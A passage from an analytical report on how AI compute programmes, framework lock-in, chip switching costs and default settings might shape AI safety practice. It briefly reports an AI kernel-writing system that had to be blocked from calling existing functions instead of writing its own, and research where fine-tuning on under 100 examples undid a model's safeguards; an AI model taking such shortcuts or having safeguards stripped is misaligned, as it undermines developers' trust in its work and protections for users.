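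Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of two supercomputers. Dawn, in Cambridge, has more than 1,000 Intel GPUs. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, cost £225 million, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and became fully operational in July 2025. It could give 1,362 groups four chips each, but training the 70-billion-weight model on all of them would take over a month if they were as fast as H100s. Its early projects included detecting skin cancer on different skin tones and monitoring the health of dairy cows. These are reasonable uses of a public machine, but they show that extra computing power doesn't increase safety research unless whoever allocates it favours such work.

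The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, reserves its machines for safety research. In 2023 it began offering free use of a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs. It credits the cluster with supporting more than 100 papers, including the one in which Zou and colleagues published their attack.

The UK AI Security Institute started its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. It offered grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon's cloud division offered up to £5 million in computing credits. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and the institute had chosen the first 60 projects, though it is too early to judge their research. The credits would pay for only about half of the 70-billion-weight training run at Karpathy's price, but they could support much more research on existing models.

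### OpenAI's 20% promise

The largest promise of computing power came from a company, OpenAI. In July 2023 its *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use "vast amounts of compute" to run it at scale, so the plan depended on the promised computing power.

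OpenAI disbanded the team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever in May 2024. Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to the promised amount, according to about six people familiar with its work. They said managers repeatedly refused the team's requests for GPUs beyond its regular budget. Leike said publicly when he resigned that the team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

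*OpenAI #16*, by Zvi, quotes a more specific figure from an April 2026 New Yorker article. Four people who worked on or closely with the team said it got 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, and a researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest machines. According to the magazine, when Leike complained, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, replied that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work.

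The promised 20% referred only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it can't be compared directly with the 1% to 2%. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and used 1,000 over the next four years, the promise would come to 20 units, or 2% of what it used.

The promise also didn't set a schedule. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect equal yearly amounts or most of the computing power in the fourth year. Equal yearly amounts would have given the team a little over 4% of the July 2023 amount in the roughly ten months it existed, so the fact that it never got near 20% doesn't prove that OpenAI had fallen behind. The refused requests and Murati's reported answer are better evidence that OpenAI did not intend to keep the promise.

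The team still produced research that outsiders could not have done at the same scale. In a paper from December 2023, it tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than they are. The researchers trained a large model on a small model's answers, mistakes included, and measured how much of the gap between the two it closed:

gap closed = (large model taught by small model − small model) / (large model taught with correct answers − small model)

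If those three scores were 72%, 60% and 80%, for example, the large model would have closed 12 points of a 20-point gap, or 60%. When a model the size of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, GPT-4 performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Only OpenAI could retrain GPT-4 this way, though others could repeat the experiment on smaller models. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

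### Whether the programmes changed the field

A programme's list of papers shows what research it supported, but some of that research would have happened anyway. The basic search that Zou and colleagues used can run on a single large GPU. Several of them worked at well-funded institutions, including Google DeepMind, and some worked at the Center for AI Safety itself. The cluster probably let them run more experiments sooner, but they could very likely have found enough GPUs elsewhere.

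OpenAI's team is another example. In June 2024, shortly after disbanding the team, the company published some of the team's work on sorting GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million patterns, some of which people could interpret. Anthropic had published a very similar study of one of its own models about two weeks earlier. Without OpenAI's team, the field would still have had this method and evidence that it worked on a large commercial model.

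The number of funded papers can also rise without any change in the field's direction. Hao and colleagues found that foundation models were the subject of 2% of accepted papers in 2022 and 35% in 2024. With growth that fast, almost any topic in the area would have gained papers. To show that it changed the field's direction, a programme would have to raise the share of researchers who work on safety. Giving chips to people who already work on safety makes them more productive but doesn't raise that share unless others join them.

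Computing programmes probably matter most when a group has the skills and permission for a project but no affordable way to run it. The amount of demand that Canada's platform turned away suggests that this is common. A programme with too many good applicants could choose among them by lottery, then compare what the winners and losers had published a few years later. If the losers published much the same work as the winners, the programme changed little. If they moved to topics that need less computing power, that would be good evidence that access to it affects what people study.

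## Switching costs and how long the influence lasts

A researcher who can't get enough Nvidia chips could rent another company's, but only if their programs run on those chips. Switching can mean rewriting code, learning new habits and waiting for someone to write missing kernels. An early choice of chip or framework can affect research for decades if switching takes too much work, but only until a better tool appears if switching is easy.

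### Path dependence and the typewriter keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if events in the distant past, including chance ones, can strongly affect the outcome. His example is the QWERTY keyboard. Around 1870 the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter so that its metal typebars would jam less often. Other inventors soon built machines that avoided the problem, and one rival keyboard had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. The United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, but by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on that layout.

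David gives three causes for this lock-in. First, typists were most useful on machines with the layout they had learned. Second, as more offices bought QWERTY machines, more typists learned QWERTY, which made the machines more useful to the next office. Third, retraining typists was expensive and changing a machine's layout was cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

CUDA gives Nvidia a similar advantage. Programmers can't run a CUDA kernel directly on another company's chip. As more people use CUDA, the stock of tuned kernels and tutorials grows. Engineers have also spent years learning to get the most out of Nvidia's chips. Wheatley (2026) writes in *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold* that Meta designed PyTorch for Nvidia's GPUs because AI researchers already preferred them.

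### Arthur's model of lock-in

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) sets out a simple model of how lock-in happens. Arthur published the best-known version in 1989. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two tools, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each tool also becomes more useful as more people adopt it, for example because its users find and fix its faults.

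Suppose that someone who prefers A values it at 10 and B at 8, and gains r for each existing user of a tool:

value of A = 10 + r × (users of A)

value of B = 8 + r × (users of B)

This person abandons A once B leads by more than (10 − 8)/r users, which is 20 users if r is 0.1 and 100 if r is 0.02. If the other half have the opposite preferences, they abandon B when A leads by the same margin. Once either tool's lead exceeds that margin, every new arrival chooses it and its lead keeps growing.

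Before then, the lead moves up or down by one at random, as in a coin-tossing game, and each tool has a 50% chance of winning. The average number of choices before lock-in is the square of the lead needed. With r at 0.1, the lead has to reach 21, which takes 441 choices. With r at 0.02, it has to reach 101, which takes 10,201. Cutting the benefit of other users to a fifth therefore makes lock-in take about 23 times as long. In a field whose tools change every few years, lock-in might then never happen.

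After lock-in, small incentives have no effect. If B leads by 500 users and r is 0.1, B is worth 48 more than A even to someone who prefers A, so a subsidy of 10 for choosing A would not change anyone's choice. Arthur adds that a subsidy large enough to work could drive B out instead of restoring a balance.

The model treats each choice as permanent, but AI researchers can choose again when they start a new project. It also assumes that nobody owns the tools, whereas Nvidia and Google can cut prices or pay for improvements. Extra users may also stop adding value beyond some number. If r is 0.1 but only the first 15 users add anything, B is never worth more than 9.5 to someone who prefers A, so that person never switches. Arthur accepts that both tools can survive in such cases.

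### Whether harmful lock-in is common

Lock-in can be harmless. Arthur imagines an island where the first drivers pick a side of the road more or less by chance. Everyone ends up on the same side, and nobody would gain by changing.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that researchers have rarely demonstrated harmful lock-in, in which people keep a worse tool even though switching would be worth the cost. In a 1990 paper they criticised David's main evidence against QWERTY, a 1940s US Navy report that retraining typists on August Dvorak's keyboard would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. They argued that the experiment had poor controls and that Dvorak, then a naval officer, may have run it himself.

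Some later work supports them. Kay's *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013) concluded that QWERTY and its foreign relatives were efficient answers to the problems their users faced. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no cases of people sticking with an inferior product in experimental markets. However, volunteers in an experiment don't have years of practice to lose, so they may not face the retraining cost that David thought important.

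David was cautious from the start, writing that the keyboard story "does not establish how much of the world works this way". He later added that judging the harm from path dependence requires difficult comparisons with histories that never happened. The need for such comparisons is also the main obstacle to proving a hardware lottery.

### Measuring the cost of leaving a chip

The cost of switching is easier to measure than the harm from staying. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh, Hooker and colleagues (2023) tested how well three frameworks worked on an Nvidia GPU and a Google TPU. For PyTorch, they ranked all 2,898 functions by how often they appeared in a large collection of public Python code. They took the 20 most common functions and five at random from each tenth of the ranking, which left 63 after they removed duplicates and replaced functions they couldn't test. They checked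 each one with the PyTorch developers' own tests, altered to run on a single chip.

Mince and colleagues found that 92% of the PyTorch functions passed all their tests on the GPU, but 44% failed at least one on the TPU, where common functions did no better than rare ones. Of the 43 functions whose speeds they could compare, 81.4% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. One sorting function took 0.157 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU.

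The main problem was the software rather than the chip. In JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind, only 3% of the functions failed on the TPU, and nearly 92% of those timed ran faster on the TPU than on the GPU.

These samples are small, so the true rates are uncertain. The 28 failures out of 63 are consistent with a true rate of roughly 33% to 57%, and the 35 slow functions out of 43 with a rate of roughly 67% to 90%. The timings may also exaggerate the delay in real work. PyTorch's TPU software compiled code before running it, and Mince and colleagues averaged only three runs of each test. If compiling took up much of the measured time, the delay would matter far less in a training run, which compiles a calculation once and repeats it thousands of times. The researchers also used a 2022 version of PyTorch, and companies have since rewritten much of the software involved.

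### New software for other chips

Hammond and colleagues used an AI system called TritorX to write 481 PyTorch operators for Meta's own chip. That is 76% of their initial list of 629, from which they removed 61, including those that use random or complex numbers. They also had to stop the AI from calling existing PyTorch functions instead of writing its own, so they added a program that rejects such code. TritorX can also write kernels for a simulated chip, which lets engineers find some problems before the chip is made.

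Google has supported PyTorch on TPUs since 2020, but Lee Howes, one of its engineering leads, admitted in The Stack's *Switching off NVIDIA AI infra could be a lot easier* that accessing TPUs through PyTorch "has always been difficult". Simpson (2026) explains in *Introducing TorchTPU* that users of the old software had to change their programs, wait a long time for code to compile and work without eager execution. In October 2026 Google released a replacement, TorchTPU, which it developed with Meta. Google wants users to be able to move a program from a GPU to a TPU by replacing "cuda" with "tpu".

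Amazon released a public beta of similar software for its Trainium chips in the same week. Simpson (2026) claims in *Introducing TorchNeuron* that developers need to change one line of a training program, or two if it uses PyTorch's compiler. Both companies use an extension point that PyTorch's developers created for new hardware, so other chip makers can do the same.

These promises deserve some scepticism because companies have made them before. AWS (2025) said in December that its updates enabled standard frameworks to run "unchanged" on Trainium, while TorchNeuron was still in private testing. A Google team writing for vLLM, a popular program for running language models, had also promised that PyTorch models would work on TPUs without code changes. The software translated PyTorch into JAX. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that this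 translation caused many problems, which TorchTPU is meant to solve.

Google and Meta have also published some test results. In *TorchTPU*, conference slides from April 2026, van Greunen, Basile and Ko (2026) reported downloading 4,315 models from Hugging Face and getting 2,968 (69%) to run on a TPU. Of the rest, 289 failed because TorchTPU lacked operators they needed, 14 operators in total. Most of the other failures came from problems with the models, their scripts or the test system. By October, according to Simpson, TorchTPU supported about 450 operators and the team had checked that the 5,000 most downloaded models ran.

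Popular models are the easiest case because engineers start with the operators that most people need. A researcher with an unusual design is more likely to need an operator that nobody has written. Mince and colleagues tested a sample of both rare and common functions, but nobody appears to have repeated their test on the new software.

Chinese companies have a stronger reason to switch, because American export controls limit which Nvidia chips they can buy. DeepSeek's models run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and the software for running V3.2-Exp on them was ready when DeepSeek released the model in September 2025. But training also requires kernels for gradients, which aren't needed to run a finished model.

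### Running correctly and running fast

A model that works on a new chip can still be slow. Van Greunen and colleagues timed training steps on TPUs in several modes. The first mode in the table is the closest to ordinary PyTorch. In the second, TorchTPU automatically groups operations, and in the third it compiles the model before running it.

| Model | One operation at a time | Grouped operations | Compiled |
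|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million weights), one TPU | 0.64 s | 0.29 s | 0.047 s |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights), one TPU | 2.0 s | 1.4 s | 0.85 s |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights), eight TPUs | 40 s | 25 s | 25 s |

Gemma trained almost 14 times faster in the best mode than in the first, on the same kind of chip. Someone who changed only one word could easily conclude that the TPU was slow.

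Design habits formed on GPUs can also make models slower on TPUs. Attention usually runs in several parallel "heads", each working with short lists of numbers. Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) say in a blog post, *TorchTPU*, that many models use lists of 64 numbers, while current TPUs are most efficient with 128 or 256. A researcher can choose a different length for a new model, but changing it in a finished one generally means more training.

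Ibarra and colleagues provide an outside measurement, though they worked closely with Google's engineers. They compared Google's Ironwood TPU with Nvidia's B200 GPU on one large open-weight model, Qwen3.5. The TPU produced up to 50% more text per dollar, mainly because it cost less. It was no faster than the GPU over most of the range they tested. Nvidia's chips still gave better value when they used a four-bit number format that Ironwood doesn't support.

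Preparing the TPU software for that model took hundreds of hours of engineering. Suppose that work took 500 hours and cost $100,000. When each user received 100 word fragments per second, the TPU was about 18.5% cheaper than the B200, so the savings would cover the engineering cost once TPUs had replaced about $540,000 of GPU computing. The largest AI companies can spend that much in a day. A research group that spends $20,000 a year on GPU computing would need 27 years to recover the cost, unless someone else published the tuned code or an AI system wrote the kernels cheaply.

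New chips are therefore likely to help companies that run a few models at huge scale before they help researchers who try many unusual ones. According to Ibarra and colleagues, Anthropic had committed to more than a million Ironwood chips by November 2025, long before TorchTPU came out.

### The move from TensorFlow to PyTorch

Researchers have already abandoned one dominant framework, TensorFlow, which makes frameworks a test of how strong lock-in is. TensorFlow came out about a year before PyTorch and had Google's support and many more users. If Arthur's model applied with a large r, new researchers would have kept choosing TensorFlow.

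Instead, most of them switched within about two years. In 2019 Horace He counted papers at leading AI conferences for the online magazine *The Gradient*. Of the papers that used either framework, only a minority used PyTorch in 2018. In 2019, 69% did at CVPR, a computer vision conference, and more than 75% did at the language conferences ACL and NAACL. In January 2020 OpenAI said it was standardising on PyTorch, and that the change had cut the time needed to try ideas in one area of research from weeks to days.

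The *Gradient* article attributed the move from TensorFlow to PyTorch mainly to PyTorch's simplicity and its resemblance to ordinary Python. Google had also annoyed users by changing TensorFlow's interface several times. TensorFlow 2.0 made eager execution the default in September 2019, but many people had to rewrite their programs to use it, and switching to PyTorch instead took little extra work.

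Switching was easy for other reasons too. Both frameworks were free, worked through Python and ran on the same Nvidia GPUs. A student starting a project had hardly any old code to convert. Companies with TensorFlow in their products risked much more by switching and did so more slowly. In the same article, TensorFlow was still slightly ahead in new job listings, with 1,541 to PyTorch's 1,437.

This is good evidence that lock-in among frameworks was weak in the late 2010s, but we can learn little from it about how hard it is to leave Nvidia, since nobody had to change chips. PyTorch may also be harder to replace now than TensorFlow was. Wheatley cites unnamed accounts that developers build more than 85% of AI applications with it. That figure is too vague to rely on, but Basile and colleagues also say that Google needs PyTorch to work well on TPUs because many potential users build their models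 in it. Like the typewriter makers who offered QWERTY, Google has adapted its machines to people's habits. Each new chip that supports PyTorch makes it easier to leave Nvidia but gives users another reason to stay with PyTorch.

### What easier switching means for safety requirements

When switching is easy, people can leave a tool that imposes a safety requirement as well as one that holds back their research. Arthur's model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose tool A leads tool B by 50 users, and its maintainers add a safety check that takes up time, lowering A's value to each user by 2. With r at 0.1, the lead is worth 5. Even someone who prefers B by 2 is better off with A by 5 − 2 − 2 = 1, so everyone keeps choosing A and running the check.

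Now suppose most programs run on either tool, so it matters less which one other people use, and r falls to 0.02. The lead is then worth only 1, and people who prefer B choose it whether or not A has the check. Those who prefer A by 2 still accept the check, but would leave if it reduced A's value to them by more than 3.

A requirement built into Nvidia's chips would therefore have less effect if users could move to TPUs by changing a word. One built into PyTorch might last longer because the same framework now runs on several companies' chips. But PyTorch's code is public, so anyone who objected could publish a version without the requirement. People have little reason to switch over a safety practice that adds almost no work or expense, but a burdensome one would probably have to apply to the alternatives as well.

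## The argument that infrastructure can steer safety practice

If the maintainers of PyTorch made it test every new model for a known fault by default, most AI researchers would have a safety check they hadn't asked for. The argument that such measures would make AI safer has five premises.

| Premise | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|
| 1. Shared tools change what researchers and developers do. | People who get a new feature go on working just like people without it. |
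| 2. Toolmakers can build some safety practices into tools, as a feature, a default, a measurement or a condition of use. | The practices that matter all need judgement or authority that no tool can supply. |
| 3. Those who control the tools have the means and a reason to do so. | They reject even cheap safety features, or can't get other contributors to accept them. |
| 4. Users will not switch away, turn the feature off or comply only in form. | Usage records show disabled checks, popular copies without the checks, or meaningless answers on required forms. |
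| 5. The practice, spread this way, makes systems safer. | Groups that adopt it have as many harmful failures as similar groups that don't. |

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chances also differ between practices, so the argument could work for a safer file format but fail for fairness testing.

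A tool's influence also depends on whether it encourages a practice or compels it. It encourages the practice if people can skip it and still use the tool, and compels it if they can't. Encouragement works only on people who are willing or who never change the default settings. Compulsion can also reach unwilling people, but it gives them a reason to stop using the tool.

### Influence that nobody intended

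The history of AI strongly supports the first premise, since GPUs, frameworks and benchmarks all changed which methods people tried. But most of that influence was unintended. For example, chips designed for video games turned out to suit neural networks.

Infrastructure's unintended influence on research is poor evidence that deliberate steering works. Graphics chips made researchers' work cheaper, so nobody had a reason to avoid them. A safety check usually slows users down or stops them from doing something, so some will look for a way around it. The famous cases are also a biased sample, because histories rarely include tools that failed to catch on, such as the Worm Community System.

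Google tried to steer researchers with TensorFlow. After its release, Google's Jeff Dean said the company hoped the community would adopt it as a way of expressing many types of machine learning algorithm (quoted in Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024, *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects*). Many researchers adopted it, but most of them soon left for PyTorch.

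DARPA's speech recognition contests are the best example of deliberate steering that worked. But the agency also offered grants, so the contests don't show that a measurement would have had the same effect without funding.

### What a tool can and can't do

Fairness toolkits, which check whether a model treats groups of people differently, show what kind of work a tool can automate. One of them, Audit-AI, follows American hiring guidelines, which include a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a model picks 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio is 35/50, or 0.7, so the model fails. A framework could easily run this calculation by default on any hiring model whose test data recorded sex.

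The calculation can't determine whether the employer should use the model at all, or who should decide. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022) examined 27 AI ethics toolkits, 16 of them from technology companies. Most presented ethics as technical work for individual engineers and data scientists. Many advised users to consult the people a system might affect, but gave little guidance on how to find or involve them. Using a toolkit to find that a model is unfair also doesn't give an engineer the authority to delay its release. Earlier research had found that pressure to release products quickly discouraged developers from raising concerns, but only one toolkit offered resources for workplace organising.

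Wong and colleagues also warn that practitioners may not see problems outside a toolkit as real ethical issues. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) similarly argues that practices such as model cards, which are short standard summaries of a model's uses and test results, favour what people can quantify over the experience of those affected. Both warnings are plausible, but Wong and colleagues studied what toolkits contain, not how people use them, and could only estimate which ones had many users.

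Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, collected 390 tools for auditing AI systems and interviewed 35 people who do or support this work. They counted 184 tools for setting and managing standards and 116 for analysing a model's performance, but only 43 for discovering harms, 13 for campaigning to get problems fixed and 2 for communicating an audit's results. Only 8% of the standards tools included any code or data. The rest were mostly documents such as statements of principle and checklists, and although a framework could display a checklist, someone would still have to think about the answers.

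Toolmakers can build practices into their tools if a computer can carry out or verify those practices. They can do much less to support practices that depend on talking to the people affected or persuading a manager.

### Who controls the tools, and what they want

Osborne and colleagues studied TensorFlow, PyTorch and Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for downloading and adapting models, when a single company ran each project. The company in charge wrote about 80% of the code changes that came from companies. A company in charge also typically employs the maintainers, who decide what goes into the official version, so it can add a safety default.

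Control of PyTorch is now less concentrated, because Meta gave the project to the non-profit Linux Foundation in September 2022. Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, cites a study which found that Meta then contributed less, chip makers contributed more, and total activity did not increase. A new safety requirement would probably now need the support of several competing companies.

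Osborne examined 43 donations of AI software to the foundation and found that companies hoped to attract outside contributors, cut development costs and influence industry standards. Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's shareholders that PyTorch's popularity had been "very valuable for us", because the company could easily use research that others did with it. A company with that motive wants to keep its users, so it has good reason to add safety features that place little burden on them or protect its reputation, and to avoid features that might drive them away.

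Companies can also use their control to block safety work. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising algorithm with data donated by volunteers. According to Ojewale and colleagues, Facebook first suggested that a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to disable the accounts, and backed down when the regulator said that was inaccurate. Ojewale and colleagues also found 12 tools that give auditors controlled access to companies' models or data, three-quarters of which came from for-profit companies. One auditor complained that access usually goes to people willing to praise the technology.

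### Whether users go along

Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey of 152 AI auditors in which 62% used existing tools, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit. The tools had spread without making audits consistent. The share of ordinary developers who use such tools is probably lower, because auditors have a professional interest in finding problems.

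However, this evidence may underestimate how well defaults would work. People have to find, install and learn to use a toolkit, while a default in PyTorch would reach people who had never looked for one. Low use of optional toolkits therefore doesn't show that most users would turn off a quick automatic check.

A safeguard in shared software may not stop people who don't want it. For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 members of a project that makes software for deepfakes, videos in which one person's face replaces another's. The project's leaders opposed using the software for pornography without the subject's consent. They considered adding a filter to block such content but decided against it, because the code was public and anyone could remove the filter. One leader feared that users would all move to a fork,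 a copy of the software with neither the filter nor the project's moderators.

Another participant thought that technical restrictions would stop many people, because those who wanted such videos mostly weren't good programmers. Nobody tested this, and it depends on whether the good programmers share versions without the restrictions. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse the software and 50 of them can remove the filter. The filter stops the other 950 if those 50 keep their versions private, but it may stop almost nobody if one of them publishes a version that is easy to find and use.

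The leaders relied on encouragement instead. They published a statement against unethical uses, refused to help people who wanted to make pornography and banned some who asked. GitHub, the website that hosted the code, went further. It put the project behind a login wall and would not remove the wall until the leaders adopted a code of conduct for contributors, which they did.

GitHub could check that the project had a code of conduct, but it learned little from this about how people used the software. One of the project's leaders said that crash reports sometimes revealed pornographic uses, which he overlooked because he needed the reports to fix bugs. Another deepfake project linked directly to a pornography website and had apparently not faced the same restrictions.

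People can also satisfy a measurement without fixing the problem behind it. The employer whose model picked 35 women could add five more at random. That would raise the ratio to 40/50, or 0.8, and the model would pass without being any better at judging women's applications.

### Whether adoption reduces harm

A safety practice can spread almost everywhere and still do little good. Suppose 1,000 teams each build one model using a framework with a new safety check, and 900 leave the check on. If half of those teams read the results, a third of the readers change their models, and half of the changes help, the check makes only 75 models safer, or 7.5% of the total, despite 90% adoption.

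The check may also measure the wrong thing. A 2023 World Privacy Forum review by Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon found that many tools in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI used faulty or discredited methods to assess qualities such as fairness and explainability (cited in François, Péran et al., 2025, *A Different Approach to AI Safety*).

People can misread the measurements from SHAP, the most popular performance-analysis tool that Ojewale and colleagues found on GitHub. SHAP estimates how much each piece of information contributed to a model's output. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a 20% chance of approval without income or postcode, 50% with income alone, 30% with postcode alone and 80% with both. Income adds 30 points if it is included first and 50 if it is included after postcode, so its contribution is the average, 40 points. By the same method, postcode contributes 20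 points.

Those figures describe how the model used the information. They don't show whether it was fair to use the postcode, or what a rejected applicant should change to get a loan. Ojewale and colleagues cite critics who say that people often misuse such scores, and note that official guidance still often recommends tools like SHAP. A mistake in a shared tool affects everyone who relies on it. A faulty tool may even do more harm than having no tool, if a team releases a bad model because it passed the tool's checks.

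*Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) makes a broader version of this criticism. It discusses the usual way to control a chatbot's behavior. People rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers train the chatbot to give highly ranked answers more often. Testers then try to provoke harmful answers (red teaming), and developers retrain the chatbot on what the testers find.

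Spelda and Stritecky argue that these practices made companies' safety claims acceptable without providing the guarantees that the public and regulators want. Testing can't cover everything, because even an ordinary program with 60 yes-or-no decisions can have 2⁶⁰ possible paths. Checking a thousand paths a second would take more than 36 million years. They also cite research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples undid a model's safeguards. Yet red teaming became so well accepted that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, called for it.

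However, a practice can prevent many harms without guaranteeing safety, as seat belts do. Spelda and Stritecky show that adopting these methods does not prove safety, but they do not show that the methods fail to reduce harm.

The best evidence that audits reduce harm comes from a few early audits of facial recognition and criminal risk assessment systems. Outside researchers and journalists tested the systems, published the results and sometimes got the systems changed. Their success depended on publicity and pressure, and Ojewale and colleagues found very few tools that help with either.

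Maintainers could test whether a built-in practice reduces harm by switching it on for a random half of new projects and counting serious failures in both halves a year later. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Ojewale and colleagues attempted such a comparison, so their studies provide much more evidence about the tools than about the tools' effects.

### Two views of open tools

The report by François and colleagues came out of the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists took part. They argued that openness helps spread safety tools. Companies that sell access to closed models usually include some protection, such as filters for harmful content, while developers who use open models often have to assemble their own. Free tools that work together would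 make this cheaper. Outsiders could also inspect the tools for faults and adapt them to other languages, and developers could keep using a version they had tested.

The participants found large gaps in the available safety tools. They knew of no open benchmark for testing whether a model is safe for children. Existing filters for child abuse images mainly recognise copies of known images, so they miss new or AI-generated ones, and some require a company's permission to use. Filters for other content mostly handle English text in chatbots. Columbia and Mozilla have since launched ROOST, a project that builds and maintains free safety software.

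Their case rests on expert judgement and a survey of tools, not on data about how many developers adopt them. Several authors worked for companies that release open models, including Meta and Mistral, though others came from groups critical of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute.

David Gray Widder, who led the deepfake study, is more sceptical. That study found that open-source licences leave developers little control over what others do with their code. This is deliberate, and according to Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022), the Free Software Foundation opposes even a licence that forbids torture. It argues that such terms would be unenforceable, and that if every developer banned something different, users would give up and buy proprietary software. Widder and colleagues think developers have more choice than they admit. For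 example, the leader who complained about his lack of control had helped choose the licence that gave up that control.

Widder also co-wrote a 2023 paper on who benefits from open AI. In Osborne's summary of this line of criticism, large companies present open source as an alternative to their own concentrated power, while using it to shape industry standards and benefit from other people's work. A leaked 2023 Google memo advised the company to "own the ecosystem and let open source work for us". Releasing software also does little to share out the chips, data and computing services that these companies own.

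A company that releases software under an open-source licence gives up control over other people's copies, but it still decides what goes into the official releases. It can therefore change what most people get by default, but it can't stop a determined user from removing a safety check.

Open tools are therefore much better at encouraging a safety practice than at compelling one. Encouragement suits the problems the convening focused on, such as mistakes by well-meaning developers and casual misuse by people with little skill, but it does little to stop capable people who intend harm. Compelling a practice generally requires controlling something users can't copy, such as a website, a cloud service or a chip.

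### Whether better tools also speed up capability research

Another objection is that better tools may help people build more powerful AI as much as they help make it safe. FlashAttention cut computing costs both for safety researchers with four GPUs and for companies training their next models. Training on human preferences has the same problem. OpenAI used it to make GPT-3 better at following instructions, and Spelda and Stritecky conclude that such methods work well for developing products but poorly for providing safety guarantees.

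Suppose a dangerous system is ten years away at the current pace, and the methods needed to control it are twelve years away. Tools that double the speed of both kinds of research would cut these times to five and six years. The dangerous system would still come first, and governments would have five fewer years to prepare. The safety methods would arrive first only if the tools sped up safety research more than 1.2 times as much as capability research.

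One reply is that leading companies will build good tools anyway, so public ones mainly help everyone else. This is fairly convincing for kernels, since large companies can pay engineers to write their own. François and colleagues quote a similar argument from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which says that most security experts favour publishing tools attackers could also use, because attackers often get them regardless. But that argument is about misuse, not the pace of research. People can also use this kind of reasoning to excuse almost anything, as the deepfake developers did when they said that others would build the same software if they stopped.

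A better reply is to choose tools that help safety much more than capability. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects reports of harm and hardly improves models' capabilities. But companies have less commercial reason to build such tools. Training on human preferences spread quickly partly because it made chatbots more useful. By contrast, Ojewale and colleagues found that tools for discovering harms were relatively scarce and relied especially on non-profits.

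## Changing defaults: safer model files and model documentation

For years, most people who shared AI models saved them in a file format that could carry harmful code, and many published them with little or no documentation. Toolmakers dealt with the file format mostly by changing defaults, so that people got a safer one without asking. To improve the documentation, they offered a template for model cards and asked people to fill it in.

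### Why defaults change behaviour

Some of the best-known evidence on defaults comes from retirement savings. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that switched from asking new employees to sign up for its savings plan to enrolling them unless they opted out. Among employees with similar lengths of service, 49% participated under the old rule and 86% under the new one, though anyone could join or leave under either.

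Changing a setting takes effort, even if it only means finding a form, and many people never notice that they have a choice. Others treat the default as advice from someone who knows more than they do. Madrian and Shea thought both inertia and implied advice influenced employees, because most automatically enrolled employees also kept the plan's default contribution and fund, which few people had picked for themselves.

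Encryption on the web is a well-measured case from software security. HTTPS encrypts what passes between a browser and a website, so that others on the network can't read or alter it. To use it, website owners once had to buy, install and renew a certificate. In late 2015 the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began giving certificates away through software that installs and renews them automatically. Hosting companies could then switch on encryption for all their customers, as WordPress.com did in April 2016 for more than a million sites with their own domain names. Let's Encrypt, using Firefox data, reported that the share of page loads that used HTTPS rose from 58% in June 2017 to 81% in February 2020.

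Defaults weren't the only cause of that rise. In July 2018 Google's Chrome browser began labelling every unencrypted page "not secure", which gave businesses a commercial reason to switch. But free automatic certificates made switching so easy that a warning label was enough to persuade many of them.

### Why opening a model file could run code

Python, the language of most AI research, includes a module called pickle that can save almost any object in a program. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python carries out when someone opens the file. These instructions can call other functions on the computer, so a person who publishes a tampered model may be able to take control of the machines that load it. PyTorch used pickle to save models because it was convenient, and PyTorch's popularity made pickle the usual format for sharing them. In 2023 the research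 group EleutherAI wrote in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* that security specialists knew about this danger but that it wasn't common knowledge among people who worked on machine learning.

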